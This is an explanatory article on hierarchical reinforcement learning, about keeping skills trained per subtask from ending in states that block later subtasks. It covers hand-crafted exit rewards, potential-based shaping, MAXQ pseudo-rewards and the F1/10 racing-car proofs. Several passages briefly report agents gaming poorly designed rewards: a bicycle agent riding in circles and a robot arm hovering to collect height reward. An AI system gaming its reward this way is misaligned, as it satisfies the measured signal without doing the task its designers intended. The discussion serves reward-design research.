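# Hand-crafted rewards and learned robustness for keeping agents able to do later subtasks

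## Subtasks, hand-offs and states that block later work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Long tasks are hard to learn this way because the agent may have to hit on a long chain of correct actions before it receives any reward. Engineers therefore often divide a task into a sequence of subtasks, each with its own completion condition, and train a separate policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each one. For example, a small racing car can learn to drive a straight, a left turn and a right turn, and then drive tracks built from those pieces. A robot arm can learn to reach, grasp and lift.

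When an agent trains on one subtask at a time, its reward doesn't reflect what comes afterwards, so it can finish a subtask in a state from which the next one is hard or impossible. Engineers can write rewards that steer the agent away from such states, or use training methods that discover which states to avoid. Jothimurugan, Hsu and colleagues (2023) argued for the second approach in *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, on the grounds that writing such rewards takes a great deal of skilled human work.

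### States, rewards and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) lays out in its standard form. At each time step, the agent perceives the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward and a new state. The racing car's state consists of four numbers: two for position, one for speed and one for heading. Its action is a steering angle and, in some versions, a throttle setting. A policy maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each available action.

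The agent's objective is the discounted sum of future rewards,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the hundredth reward counts for about 37% of its face value; at $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts at all. The value of a state under a policy, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the expected discounted sum when the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The optimal value, $V^{\star}(s)$, is the highest value that any policy could achieve from $s$. Reward and value can come apart. A state may pay a large reward on arrival and still have a low value, because little reward can follow it.

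Training usually proceeds in episodes. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes how each episode ends with a reset to a standard starting state or to a draw from a standard distribution of starting states, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. This is convenient, but if the episode for a right turn stops at the end of the turn, so does the sum of rewards, and the agent loses no reward for finishing in an awkward position.

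### Skills and hand-offs

A skill is a policy trained to complete one subtask. Much of the literature uses the term "option" instead, following Sutton and colleagues. They define an option as a policy with an initiation set (the states in which the agent may start it) and a termination condition (the probability of stopping in each state). In their example of opening a door, the policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, and the termination condition is met when the door is open.

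A robot may not be able to open a door just because one is present, so work on hand-offs needs a stricter meaning of "initiation set". *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training simulated robots to assemble furniture, defines a skill's initiation set as the states from which the skill succeeds. It defines the termination set as the final states of the skill's successful runs. The looser and stricter meanings of "initiation set" can differ greatly. In the formalism of Jothimurugan and colleagues, a skill may start in any state where its subtask is not yet complete, whether or not it would succeed from there.

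The hand-off is the moment when one skill stops and the next takes over, and the exit state is the state the agent is in at that moment. Two skills chain reliably when every exit state of the earlier one lies in the initiation set of the later one:

$$T_{i-1} \subseteq I_i$$

where $T_{i-1}$ is the termination set of skill $i-1$ and $I_i$ the initiation set of skill $i$. Real initiation sets have soft edges, since most skills succeed from a given state only some of the time.

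The racing car shows how an agent can complete one subtask in a state that leaves it unable to do the next. In *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021) simulated a small car on tracks 1.5 metres wide, built from straights and from left and right turns of 90 and 120 degrees. Driving through one such segment is a subtask, which the car completes on reaching the exit region, even if it is close to a wall and facing it. The throttle is fixed, the top speed is 2.4 metres per second, the controller sets the steering ten times a second, and the car has crashed once its centre comes within 15 centimetres of a wall. If the car leaves a bend at top speed, 30 centimetres from a wall and pointing straight at it, it covers the remaining 15 centimetres in about 0.06 seconds. Barring an implausibly sharp turn, it crashes before the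 controller makes a second steering decision.

Household robots have the same difficulty. Rui, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition*, tested skills for jobs such as making popcorn in a simulated home. The navigation, grasping, placing and door-opening skills succeeded in 77 to 100% of trials when they started from clean snapshots of human demonstrations, though the samples were small. When each skill had to start where the previous one stopped, the robot completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average and almost no whole tasks. A robot sent to fetch a can would stop where the can was visible but out of reach, or would open a door and lose sight of the next object as a result.

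### Unfamiliar states and blocking states

Two different failures can produce such results, and people often confuse them. In the first, the exit state may be unfamiliar because the next skill's training never included it. For example, the car may leave the bend at a slight angle, still able to continue, but then steer badly only because every training run on the next segment began exactly in the centre. More training from such states can fix this. An engineer can widen the start-state distribution by hand, or dataset aggregation can widen it automatically by adding the states that current policies reach to the training set.

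Other exit states are blocking, meaning they are hard or impossible to continue from, no matter which policy takes over. Training the next skill more on these states does not help much, so the earlier skill has to end in a different state.

The two value functions make the distinction exact. Count only the rewards of the remaining subtasks, and let $\pi$ stand for the later skills as trained. In an unfamiliar state $V^{\pi}$ is low but $V^{\star}$ is high, and the gap between them is what better training of the later skills could recover. In a blocking state $V^{\star}$ itself is low. Since $V^{\pi}$ can never exceed $V^{\star}$, the later skills cannot make up the loss. (Continuation value, the reward the agent can still expect from later subtasks given its exit state, puts this idea to work in training.)

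Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, give a clear example of familiarizing a skill with the states in which it will start. They split picking up a cube into reaching, grasping and lifting. After training each skill, they ran it 500 times, stored the simulator's full state at every success, and started the next skill's training from states drawn at random from these. Tested alone, the three skills succeeded in 97.8, 94.0 and 98.7% of trials. In the chain, they succeeded in 95.6, 91.2 and 98.5% of the runs that reached them. Each skill's success rate was thus less than three percentage points lower in the chain than alone, and 85.8% of full runs succeeded. However, the order never varied, so no skill had to follow more than one other.

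Dataset aggregation alone was not enough in one of Jothimurugan and colleagues' environments, where a robot crosses a series of identical rooms, leaving each by the left, right or upper exit as instructed. Skills trained this way could not get through long sequences. The robot sometimes left through the left half of an exit, which made the right-hand exit of the next room hard to reach. Jothimurugan and colleagues attribute the failure mostly to exit states of this kind, which remained poor starting points even after the skills had practised from them. In a starker example, *ManiSkillFormer* (2026), which presents a system for composing robot skills, reports that when the gripper takes hold of an object's edge from the wrong direction, the grasp is complete but the later rotation cannot pour.

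The failure alone often doesn't show which kind it is, because $V^{\star}$ is unknown. Experimenters can change one part of the exit state and see whether the next skill recovers. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*, did this for 640 hand-offs between skills of a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Mean success was 98.0% when skills ran alone and 14.2% when one directly followed another. Returning the arm to its usual starting pose raised it to 82.8%. With the arm reset, hiding displaced objects from the camera made no significant difference, but physically putting them back raised success to 92.8%, because the arm had been colliding with them.

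Their results also show that a state can block some subtasks but not others. With the middle drawer left open, the robot failed all ten attempts to push a plate but succeeded in all ten attempts to turn on the stove. Of nine possible next skills, the robot performed five much worse with the drawer open and three almost as well as before. An engineer who wants to rule out bad exit states therefore has to know, or guess, which subtasks may come next.

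*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for counting the open drawer as a blocking state. Its kitchen skills averaged 79% success when run alone, so a three-skill chain would succeed about half the time if hand-offs did no harm. On ten chains selected for poor results, success fell from 88.5% after one skill to 34.3% after two and 7.6% after three. Further training on 581 demonstrations that began at hand-offs raised three-skill success to 11.4%, and ten times as many demonstrations raised it only to 11.7%. Resetting the scene to its original state raised it to 51.8%. This support is limited because the paper did not test training on a wider variety of scenes, and because a robot can shut a drawer.

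"Impossible for any policy" always means any policy limited to the allowed actions and time. The car in the 2023 experiments could change its throttle as well as its steering, so it might have escaped from positions that the car with fixed throttle could not escape.

### Human work against generalisation

Jothimurugan and colleagues write that skills trained with hand-crafted rewards "generalize well", but that the approach "relies heavily on human time and expertise". As evidence of generalization, they cite a 2021 racing-car study that all four of them co-wrote. Its reward favoured staying near the middle of the track after most turns, and the resulting controllers could drive any sequence of the five segment types. Their 2023 alternative trains skills against an opponent that picks the next subtask, so nobody has to specify which states are good ones for a subtask to end in.

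An older objection is that such knowledge should not go into the reward at all. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* advises using the reward to express what the agent should achieve, not how. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take pieces but lose the game. Nouri and colleagues had a small problem of this kind when they rewarded the height of the cube. The arm hovered partway up and collected reward without finishing the lift.

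"Generalise" can mean at least three things in this debate, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others. The most modest meaning is handling known subtasks in new orders. Even this is very useful, because nobody can train on every sequence. Ten skills, each used at most once, give 5,040 four-step sequences, and five segment types give about 300 quadrillion tracks of 25 segments. Both the 2021 and the 2023 car experiments test this kind of generalisation, using subtasks that people chose beforehand.

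Coping with new subtasks is harder. Nouri and colleagues froze their reaching, grasping and lifting skills and trained one more, placing, so that the arm could stack one cube on another. It succeeded in 71.6% of trials. Placing needed its own reward and training, but it could make use of the states in which the old skills ended, even though it had played no part in those skills' training.

The remaining meaning is coping with changed physical conditions, such as a different layout, surface, sensor or robot. Wagh and colleagues built a monitor that detects when a skill has stalled. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.90 in simulation. On a real arm it scored between 0.63 and 0.67, which was not distinguishable from chance with 45 trials. Some tests mix the meanings. Nouri and colleagues moved the doors and goals in a grid of four rooms, which could change both the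 geometry and the required sequence of subtasks. Their skills reached the goal in 55.5% of trials on unseen layouts, compared with 2.0% for a single policy trained on the whole task.

### What people have to supply

A fair comparison has to count human work wherever it enters, and it enters in six main places.

| Human input | What people decide or provide | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward terms | What earns or costs reward beyond success itself, and how much | Separate formulas for reaching, grasping and lifting (Nouri and colleagues) |
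| Subtask boundaries | Where one subtask ends and the next begins | Five types of track segment (Jothimurugan and colleagues) |
| Start-state distributions | The states from which practice begins | Uniform draws from a region at the start of each segment (Ivanov and colleagues) |
| Demonstrations | Recorded examples of the subtask done well | A fixed set of expert runs for each assembly step (Lee and colleagues) |
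| Resets | A means of putting the world into a chosen state | Reloading stored simulator states (Nouri and colleagues) |
| Success detectors | A test of whether the subtask is complete | A model that judges camera images, with people reviewing its verdicts on single skills (Rui and colleagues) |

Start-state distributions and resets are easy to confuse. The distribution specifies where practice should begin, and the reset puts the world in that state. A reset may take one command in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone may have to close the drawer and put the bowl back.

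Removing one input can make a method depend more on the others. Nouri and colleagues used no demonstrations, but they wrote a reward for every skill, chose the boundaries and success tests, scripted the gripper to close, relied on simulator resets, and supplied a hand-written plan for each layout of the rooms.

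## How much an exit state is worth to the subtasks that follow

When an agent trains on one subtask alone and completes it in $T$ steps, a number that depends on its own choices, its objective is

$$J_{\text{alone}} = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that chance affects. The sum leaves out the continuation value of the exit state $s_T$. With $W(s_T)$ for that value, the full objective is

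$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T + \gamma^{T} W(s_T)\right]$$

The extra term is a terminal reward that the agent receives once, when it exits the subtask. If $W$ is exact, $J$ equals the expected reward of the whole remaining task. The agent can therefore still train in short episodes of one subtask each and learn to finish in states from which the later subtasks go well.

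Both approaches to bad exit states supply $W$ or a substitute for it. An engineer who writes a bonus for good exit states is guessing at $W$, or at least at which exit states have a higher $W$. Jothimurugan and colleagues estimate $W$ during training. When the agent reaches an exit state, the episode ends and the agent receives a reward equal to the current estimate of what the later subtasks are worth from that state, assuming the least favourable subtask comes next.

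The continuation value also depends on which subtasks follow and how well the agent performs them. An estimate based on the agent's current skills ($V^{\pi}$) penalises unfamiliar exit states as well as those that block later subtasks. Early in training, when the next skill is still poor, it can steer the agent away from an exit state that would have been fine after more practice.

### Two exits

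Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a subtask has two exits. The agent can reach exit A in three steps or exit B in five, and each gives a reward of 10. The agent receives this reward and any additional terminal reward in the exit state, so taking $k$ steps to exit multiplies both by $0.9^k$. The next subtask is either a left turn or a right turn. From A, a left turn is worth 8 and a right turn 1. From B, either turn is worth 6.

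| What the agent takes into account | Exit A | Exit B | Better exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the current subtask | $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$ | $0.9^5 \times 10 = 5.90$ | A |
| A left turn always follows | $0.9^3 \times 18 = 13.12$ | $0.9^5 \times 16 = 9.45$ | A |
| The worse of the two turns follows | $0.9^3 \times 11 = 8.02$ | $0.9^5 \times 16 = 9.45$ | B |
| Each turn follows half the time | $0.9^3 \times 14.5 = 10.57$ | $0.9^5 \times 16 = 9.45$ | A |

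An agent trained on this subtask alone picks A because A is closer. B is better in the worst case, so it suits someone who needs the car to cope with any track. A is better on average when left and right turns are equally common, because it gains more on left turns than it loses on right turns. It stays better on average as long as left turns make up more than 28% of the total, so it suits someone whose tracks mostly turn left.

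Now suppose that an engineer sees cars leaving through A and failing at right turns, and adds a bonus $b$ at B. The agent, still training on this subtask alone, switches to B once

$$0.9^5 (10 + b) > 0.9^3 \times 10$$

which means a bonus above about 2.35. The engineer doesn't need to know the values 8, 1 and 6, because any bonus above the threshold produces the choice that is best in the worst case. This tolerance is a real advantage of writing rewards by hand. However, the same bonus sends the agent to B even if a left turn always follows, and it then collects 9.45 instead of 13.12.

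Learned rewards for exit states can go wrong in a similar way. If the agent learns them from an even mixture of turns, it will choose A and collect only 8.02 on a track where every next turn is to the right. Both hand-crafted and learned rewards reflect some assumption about what comes next.

An agent that knows the next subtask before it chooses an exit can do better than one that always takes the same exit. It takes A before left turns and B before right turns, and with equal numbers of each it averages 11.28, compared with 10.57 for always taking A. However, the skill has to learn a different way of finishing for each possible next subtask.

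### Shaping that cannot change the best exit

Reward shaping adds terms to a reward to guide learning, but careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known cases of this to the form of the added reward. In one case, recounted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides of the same title, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect reward. An agent can gain reward by circling whenever it is rewarded for moving closer to a goal and not penalized for moving away.

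The remedy is to charge for moving away exactly what the agent earned for moving closer. A designer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is a function that assigns a score to every state, and adds to each step from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng and colleagues proved that this potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that any other reward for moving between states can make the agent learn a worse policy, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

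The reason is visible when the shaping rewards of one run are added up, each with its discount:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t} \Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The term for each state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so only the terms for the first and last states remain. (Here $T$ is the number of steps, not a termination set.) The agent cannot influence $\Phi(s_0)$, since it doesn't choose where it starts. In a task that never ends, the last state's term shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows, provided that $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. If the episode ends, that term remains and depends on where the agent stops.

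*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that, in episodes with several possible exits, if the potential is zero in every exit state, the shaping rewards of every run add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of the exits doesn't change. In the two-exit example, such shaping subtracts the same amount from 7.29 and from 5.90. Giving the state just before B a potential of 10 would therefore not make the agent prefer B. The agent gains $0.9^4 \times 10 = 6.56$ by entering that state on its fourth step, but loses 6.56 when it moves to the exit on its fifth, so it still does better at A.

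This kind of shaping can still make learning faster. For an agent that uses Q-learning with a table of value estimates, it has the same effect as adding each state's potential to the initial estimates. But it cannot correct a preference for the wrong exit, even if the designer knows a lot about the states along the way.

A non-zero potential at the exits can change which policy is optimal. Grześ gives an example with two goals, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If the potential is 1,000 at the zero-reward goal and 10 at the 100-reward goal, then entering the zero-reward goal brings $1000\gamma$ and entering the other brings $100 + 10\gamma$. The agent therefore prefers the zero-reward goal for any discount factor above 10/99 (about 0.1). Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. This doesn't help, because the discounted sum of shaping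 rewards then contains the term $\gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})$, so the potential one step before the exit distorts the choice instead.

Grześ treats this as an error and prevents it by setting the potential to zero wherever a training run stops, including when it stops only because time is up. But the leftover term $\gamma^T \Phi(s_T)$ has the same form as the terminal reward $\gamma^T W(s_T)$, so someone who wants the agent to take later subtasks into account can use it deliberately. With potentials of 1 at A and 6 at B, the agent's options have the values in the worst-case row of the table, minus a constant, and it picks B.

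The exits' potentials have to differ according to how much each exit is worth to the later subtasks. Grześ shows that, without discounting, giving every exit the same potential does not change which exit the agent chooses. With discounting, it favours whichever exit the agent can reach sooner. In the example, adding 5 at both exits widens A's lead from 1.39 to 2.08.

The effect of a potential also depends on whether the agent trains on the whole sequence or on one subtask alone. If it trains on the whole sequence with a single potential, the first subtask leaves $+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ at the hand-off, the next one begins with $-\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, and the two cancel. If training stops at the hand-off, nothing cancels the first term. So the guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy for the whole task does not carry over to a skill trained alone, unless the exit potentials are zero. If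 they are zero, shaping leaves the skill's best policy unchanged, so that policy still ignores later subtasks.

Choosing the potential brings back the original problem of estimating how much a state is worth. Ng and colleagues suggested the optimal value function, $\Phi = V^{\star}$. In a deterministic environment, the shaped reward $r + \gamma V^{\star}(s') - V^{\star}(s)$ is then zero for a best action and negative for any other, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. If $V^{\star}$ is defined over the whole task, its value at an exit state is the best achievable continuation value. But *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that the suggestion is circular, since anyone who has $V^{\star}$ has already solved the task. It proposes using the agent's current value estimate as the potential and updating it during training. Ng and colleagues also described ways to build potentials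 from the distance to a goal or from progress through subgoals, which amount to human guesses at $V^{\star}$.

### Pseudo-rewards

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, made the terminal reward part of the definition of a subtask. In MAXQ, a programmer writes down a hierarchy of subtasks. Each subtask has a test for when it ends, a list of actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for each final state, which the programmer sets according to how desirable that state is. The pseudo-reward affects what the agent learns to do within the subtask but does not count toward the reward for the whole task.

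Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. Each action has a reward of $-1$, and a delivery adds 20. MAXQ splits the value of an action into the reward expected while the action runs and the reward expected from then until the current subtask ends. For instance, if the taxi is one square from the passenger and needs eight more actions after the pickup, the total value is 10: $-1$ for the move, $-1$ for the pickup that completes the fetching subtask, and 12 for completing the delivery. The 12 is counted at the top level of the hierarchy. It doesn't affect the agent's decisions within the fetching subtask, where the sum stops at the pickup.

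This does no harm in the taxi task, because fetching always ends in the same place with the passenger aboard. It can do harm in a maze with two rooms connected by two doors. A robot starts in the left room, receives a reward of −1 for each move, and has to reach a goal in the right room. The goal is two moves from the far side of the upper door and six from the far side of the lower door. If the subtask "leave the room" has a pseudo-reward of zero at both doors, the robot learns to take the nearer door. But the upper door is still the better choice when it is up to three moves farther away than the lower one.

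The robot's policy is recursively optimal, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. It is not hierarchically optimal, because another policy that fits the programmer's hierarchy earns a higher total reward. Setting the pseudo-rewards to the continuation values, $-2$ at the upper door and $-6$ at the lower one, makes the recursively optimal policy hierarchically optimal too. The agent in the two-exit example that trains alone and picks A is also recursively optimal, with a pseudo-reward of zero at each exit.

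Dietterich deliberately accepted the weaker standard, recursive optimality, because it lets the agent learn a subtask without reference to where it will be used, so the programmer can reuse it elsewhere. In the taxi problem, one navigation skill serves for both fetching and delivering passengers. The skill can also ignore much of the state, such as whether a passenger is aboard, which makes learning much faster. A hierarchically optimal skill depends on the subtasks around it, so the agent may have to relearn it if what follows changes. A recursively optimal skill can be easy to reuse because its training ignores what follows, but for the same reason it may perform badly in every sequence where it is used.

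*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that a programmer can choose between these standards for each MAXQ subtask by giving it the relevant features of the wider task as parameters. If "leave the room" takes the final destination as a parameter, the robot can learn which door to use for each destination. But each parameter value defines a separate subtask to learn, and the programmer has to know which features matter.

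Dietterich acknowledged that guessing the right pseudo-rewards can be difficult, and in practice he used a simpler scheme. He gave successful final states a pseudo-reward of 0 and all others a large fixed penalty, such as $-100$. The agent learns to avoid failure, but every successful exit has the same pseudo-reward, so a racing car could still finish a turn facing the wall.

A badly guessed pseudo-reward can lose the robot an arbitrarily large amount of reward. Suppose that entering the square in front of the maze's upper door gives a reward of $-L$, with $L$ large. The robot should then use the lower door, but if the programmer has attached a pseudo-reward of $-10L$ to that door, the robot goes through the upper one and loses $L$.

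An algorithm can also revise the guesses. Dietterich credits Dean and Lin with a 1995 method that starts with a guess at each exit's value, solves the subtasks, computes what each exit is worth under the resulting policy, and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the subtasks repeatedly, which isn't always faster than solving the original problem in one piece.

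### Learning the value of leaving

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) kept hierarchical optimality as the aim while letting the agent ignore irrelevant parts of the state. A programmer writes a partial program in ALisp, an extension of Lisp, and leaves some choices for the agent to learn. A taxi program might specify that the taxi serves one passenger after another, but leave open which passenger to take and which way to drive.

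Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain how this system splits the value of a choice $u$ in a situation $\omega$ (the state of the environment together with the current place in the program):

$$Q(\omega, u) = Q_r(\omega, u) + Q_c(\omega, u) + Q_e(\omega, u)$$

$Q_r$ is the reward expected while $u$ runs, and $Q_c$ is the reward expected from then until the current subroutine ends. MAXQ has both terms. The new term, $Q_e$, is the reward expected after the subroutine ends, which is the continuation value averaged over the exit states that $u$ may lead to. The agent learns $Q_e$ from experience, so the programmer doesn't have to assign a value to each exit state.

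Marthi and colleagues compared learners with and without $Q_e$ on a six-by-six grid with two waiting passengers, whose generosity varied. The taxi stays where it is after each delivery, so a generous passenger with a remote destination leaves it badly placed for the next job. The learner without $Q_e$ took such passengers too often, but over ten runs it settled on a policy only slightly worse than the one learned with $Q_e$. The size of the loss depends on how much the exits differ in value, and in this small world they differed little.

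If a subroutine can end in only one state, as when the taxi drives to a given square, every choice within it has the same $Q_e$, so the agent can ignore the term. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers had not noticed the problem with recursive optimality because each of their subtasks had a single final state. But Marthi and colleagues expect this condition to hold rarely in practice. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, for example, different routes to the same square can leave different amounts of fuel and so end in different states. Marthi and colleagues' argument also assumes no discounting, because with discounting $Q_e$ depends on how long the agent takes to reach the exit, even if there is only one exit state.

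$Q_e$ covers all later reward, so it may depend on almost every variable in the environment. Marthi and colleagues therefore avoid learning it directly. Their agent learns how likely each choice is to lead to each exit state. When one subroutine calls another, the program calculates the value of each exit state from the values at the calling level and passes it down. The agent combines these exit values with the probabilities to get $Q_e$.

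The calculation can leave out a variable if the subroutine's choices don't affect it and its contribution to later reward is simply added to the rest. In one test, Marthi and colleagues added traffic that changed after each delivery and sometimes led to a toll. The agent had trouble learning which passengers to choose when the exit probabilities included traffic, but it learned as fast as it had in the world without traffic when they left traffic out.

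This simplification fails when a choice affects how much all later rewards count. If some squares are cliffs that end the episode, choosing a passenger in the mountains puts all future fares at risk, and the agent has to weigh everything it might lose. Blocking exit states often affect all later rewards in the same way. For example, a racing car that leaves a bend facing a wall loses the reward from every remaining segment.

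More recent theory also tries to avoid asking people for exit values. In *Realizable Abstractions*, Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) observe that an earlier algorithm with proven guarantees required "exit profiles" as input, and that these are unlikely to be known in practice. In their method, people divide the states into blocks and supply a simplified decision process over the blocks. That process gives each skill a target of moving from one block to a particular neighbour with high enough probability and in few enough steps. The agent then learns the skill by maximising reward subject to meeting this target. Because the chance of reaching a given exit depends on where the agent entered the block, the targets can depend on the previous block as well as the current one. The algorithm corrects inaccurate reward estimates in the simplified process, but it cannot change how the states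 are divided.

All these methods rely on people to specify the structure of the task. For MAXQ, they must supply the hierarchy, completion tests and pseudo-rewards. ALisp needs a partial program but no exit values, although the later simplifications require someone to specify which variables a subroutine affects. There is little evidence of generalisation. Andre and Russell report that learned skills transferred from one problem to another, but they tested their methods on two variants of the taxi world. Dietterich's navigation skill works in two places within one task. Neither result involves an exit region like the racing car's, which covers a continuous range of positions, speeds and headings.

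## Hand-crafted rewards in the F1/10 racing car

Ivanov and colleagues wrote a reward that trains a simulated F1/10 car, modelled on a racing car a tenth of full size, to return towards the middle of the lane after a turn. The car then leaves every segment in nearly the same state, so an engineer doesn't need to score every state in which it might leave a bend, which wouldn't be possible. Ivanov and colleagues then proved by computer that the trained car can drive any sequence of their five segment types without hitting a wall.

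### The reward for a turn

Ivanov and colleagues trained two versions of the car. One receives its exact position relative to the corners of the turn. The other has only a LiDAR sensor, which measures the distance to the nearest wall along each of 21 laser beams, up to 5 metres away. In both versions, the reward for each step of a right turn is

$$r = \begin{cases} 5 - w_i\,\varphi^2 - w_m\,d & \text{before the turn} \\ 5 - 3h & \text{during the turn} \\ 5 + 10\,\delta - w_m\,d & \text{after the turn} \\ -100 & \text{on a crash} \end{cases}$$

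where $\varphi$ is the steering angle, $d$ is the car's distance from the middle of the lane, $h$ is the angle between the car's heading and the direction in which the turn ends, and $\delta$ is the distance the car covers in that step along the new direction. The weights $w_i$ and $w_m$ depend on the turn and the sensor:

| Controller | Steering weight $w_i$ | Off-centre weight $w_m$ |
|---|---|---|
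| Exact position, both turns | 0.05 | 2 |
| LiDAR, 90-degree turn | 0 | 3 |
| LiDAR, 120-degree turn | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The signs in the paper are inconsistent. The paper subtracts the steering and off-centre terms in its formula but lists their weights as negative, and it lists the crash penalty as plus 100. Taken literally, this would reward the car for driving close to the walls and for crashing. The paper's text describes all three as penalties, so the formula above treats them that way.

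The car gets 5 points for each safe step and loses 100 for a crash, so its basic aim is to stay off the walls. A reward for every step survived can teach an agent to move slowly, but this car cannot slow down because its throttle is fixed.

The steering penalty favours smooth driving. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used an earlier version in *Case Study*, where they trained the same model of car to take a single 90-degree turn. Their reward was $10 - 0.05\varphi^2$ per step and $-100$ for a crash. They wanted smooth steering because it makes a controller easier to verify. But at the full 15 degrees of steering, the penalty is 11.25, more than the 10 the car earns for a safe step, so they switched it off in turns to keep training from settling on a poor policy. The 2021 reward also leaves it out during the turn.

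During the turn, the heading term signals the direction of the track. If $h$ is in radians, as headings are elsewhere in the paper, a car entering a 90-degree turn initially loses 4.7 of its 5 points per step. In a 120-degree turn it loses 6.3, so its reward per step is negative until it has turned about 25 degrees. Leaving the middle of the track is not penalized here, so the car can choose its own line.

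After the turn, the car earns points for progress, about 2.4 per step at top speed, and loses points for being off centre. It crashes if it strays more than 0.6 metres from the middle, so the off-centre penalty never exceeds 1.8 points per step, or 0.3 in the 120-degree LiDAR case. Although this penalty is small, it has the most influence on the exit state. It stands in for the continuation value, on the guess that the middle of the lane is a good position whatever comes next. That is a sensible compromise when the next turn may go either way. The reward has no separate term for heading after the turn, but the car must point along the lane to stay in the middle.

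The off-centre penalty applies at every step and is never offset later, so unlike potential-based shaping, it changes which policy is best, as Ivanov and colleagues intended. The 2019 reward had no terms for heading, progress or lane position, and it was adequate for a car that only had to get through one turn. They added these terms when the car had to finish each segment in a state that suited the next.

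These reward terms use knowledge that any driver has. The weights are harder to choose because they differ between turns and between sensors, and the paper gives no rule for setting them. Ivanov and colleagues went through the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before they could verify the result. They also found it hard to train a car to stay in the middle after a 120-degree turn. They do not report how many hours of human work this took.

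### Two controllers for five segments

For each version of the car, Ivanov and colleagues trained only two controllers, one for 90-degree right turns and one for 120-degree right turns. On left turns, the software mirrors the sensor readings and reverses the steering command. The 90-degree controller also drives the straights, because it keeps the car close to the middle. Each controller is a small neural network with two hidden layers. Its training covered 200,000 simulated steps, equivalent to about five and a half hours of driving, and took about 15 minutes.

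The LiDAR car also has to determine which segment it is in. One extra network identifies the segment the car is entering, and five others, one for each segment type, detect when the car has left it. If the first network misidentifies the segment, the exit detector for that segment type should detect the error at the next step and trigger a new prediction. The car therefore doesn't need a map of the track.

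For comparison, Ivanov and colleagues trained single networks on one complete track. They tried three network sizes for each version of the car, with up to 256 neurons per layer, and averaged the results over five training runs. None of these networks completed a safe lap. They concede that a larger network or a different reward might have succeeded. The comparison also favours the divided approach, because people had already cut the track into segments for it.

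They concluded that training by segments requires less expert knowledge than training on the whole track. Jothimurugan and colleagues later complained about the expertise that hand-crafted rewards require. The two claims are compatible because the 2021 study compares such rewards with a single network for the whole track, while the 2023 study compares them with a method that learns which exit states are good.

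### Two conditions that cover every track

The proof uses two regions for each segment type $q$. The pre-region $P_q$ is a set of states in which the car may enter the segment, and the post-region $Q_q$ is a set of states in which it must leave. Ivanov and colleagues need two conditions to hold:

1. From every state in $P_q$, the car reaches $Q_q$ without hitting a wall and without first leaving the segment in some other state.
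2. For every pair of types $q$ and $q'$, every state in $Q_q$ lies in $P_{q'}$ once its coordinates are measured from the start of the new segment.

The first condition requires that the pre-region be part of the skill's initiation set and that every run starting there end in the post-region. The second requires the chaining condition $T_{i-1} \subseteq I_i$ to hold for all 25 ordered pairs of segment types.

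Suppose the car starts in the pre-region of the first segment. The first condition guarantees that it safely reaches the post-region. The second guarantees that it is then in the pre-region of the next segment, whatever its type, so the same argument applies again. This holds for any order and number of segments, so proofs about five single segments and checks of 25 pairs cover every possible track.

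The pairwise checks are easy because each region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit on each variable. A computer only has to check that the corners of one box fall inside another.

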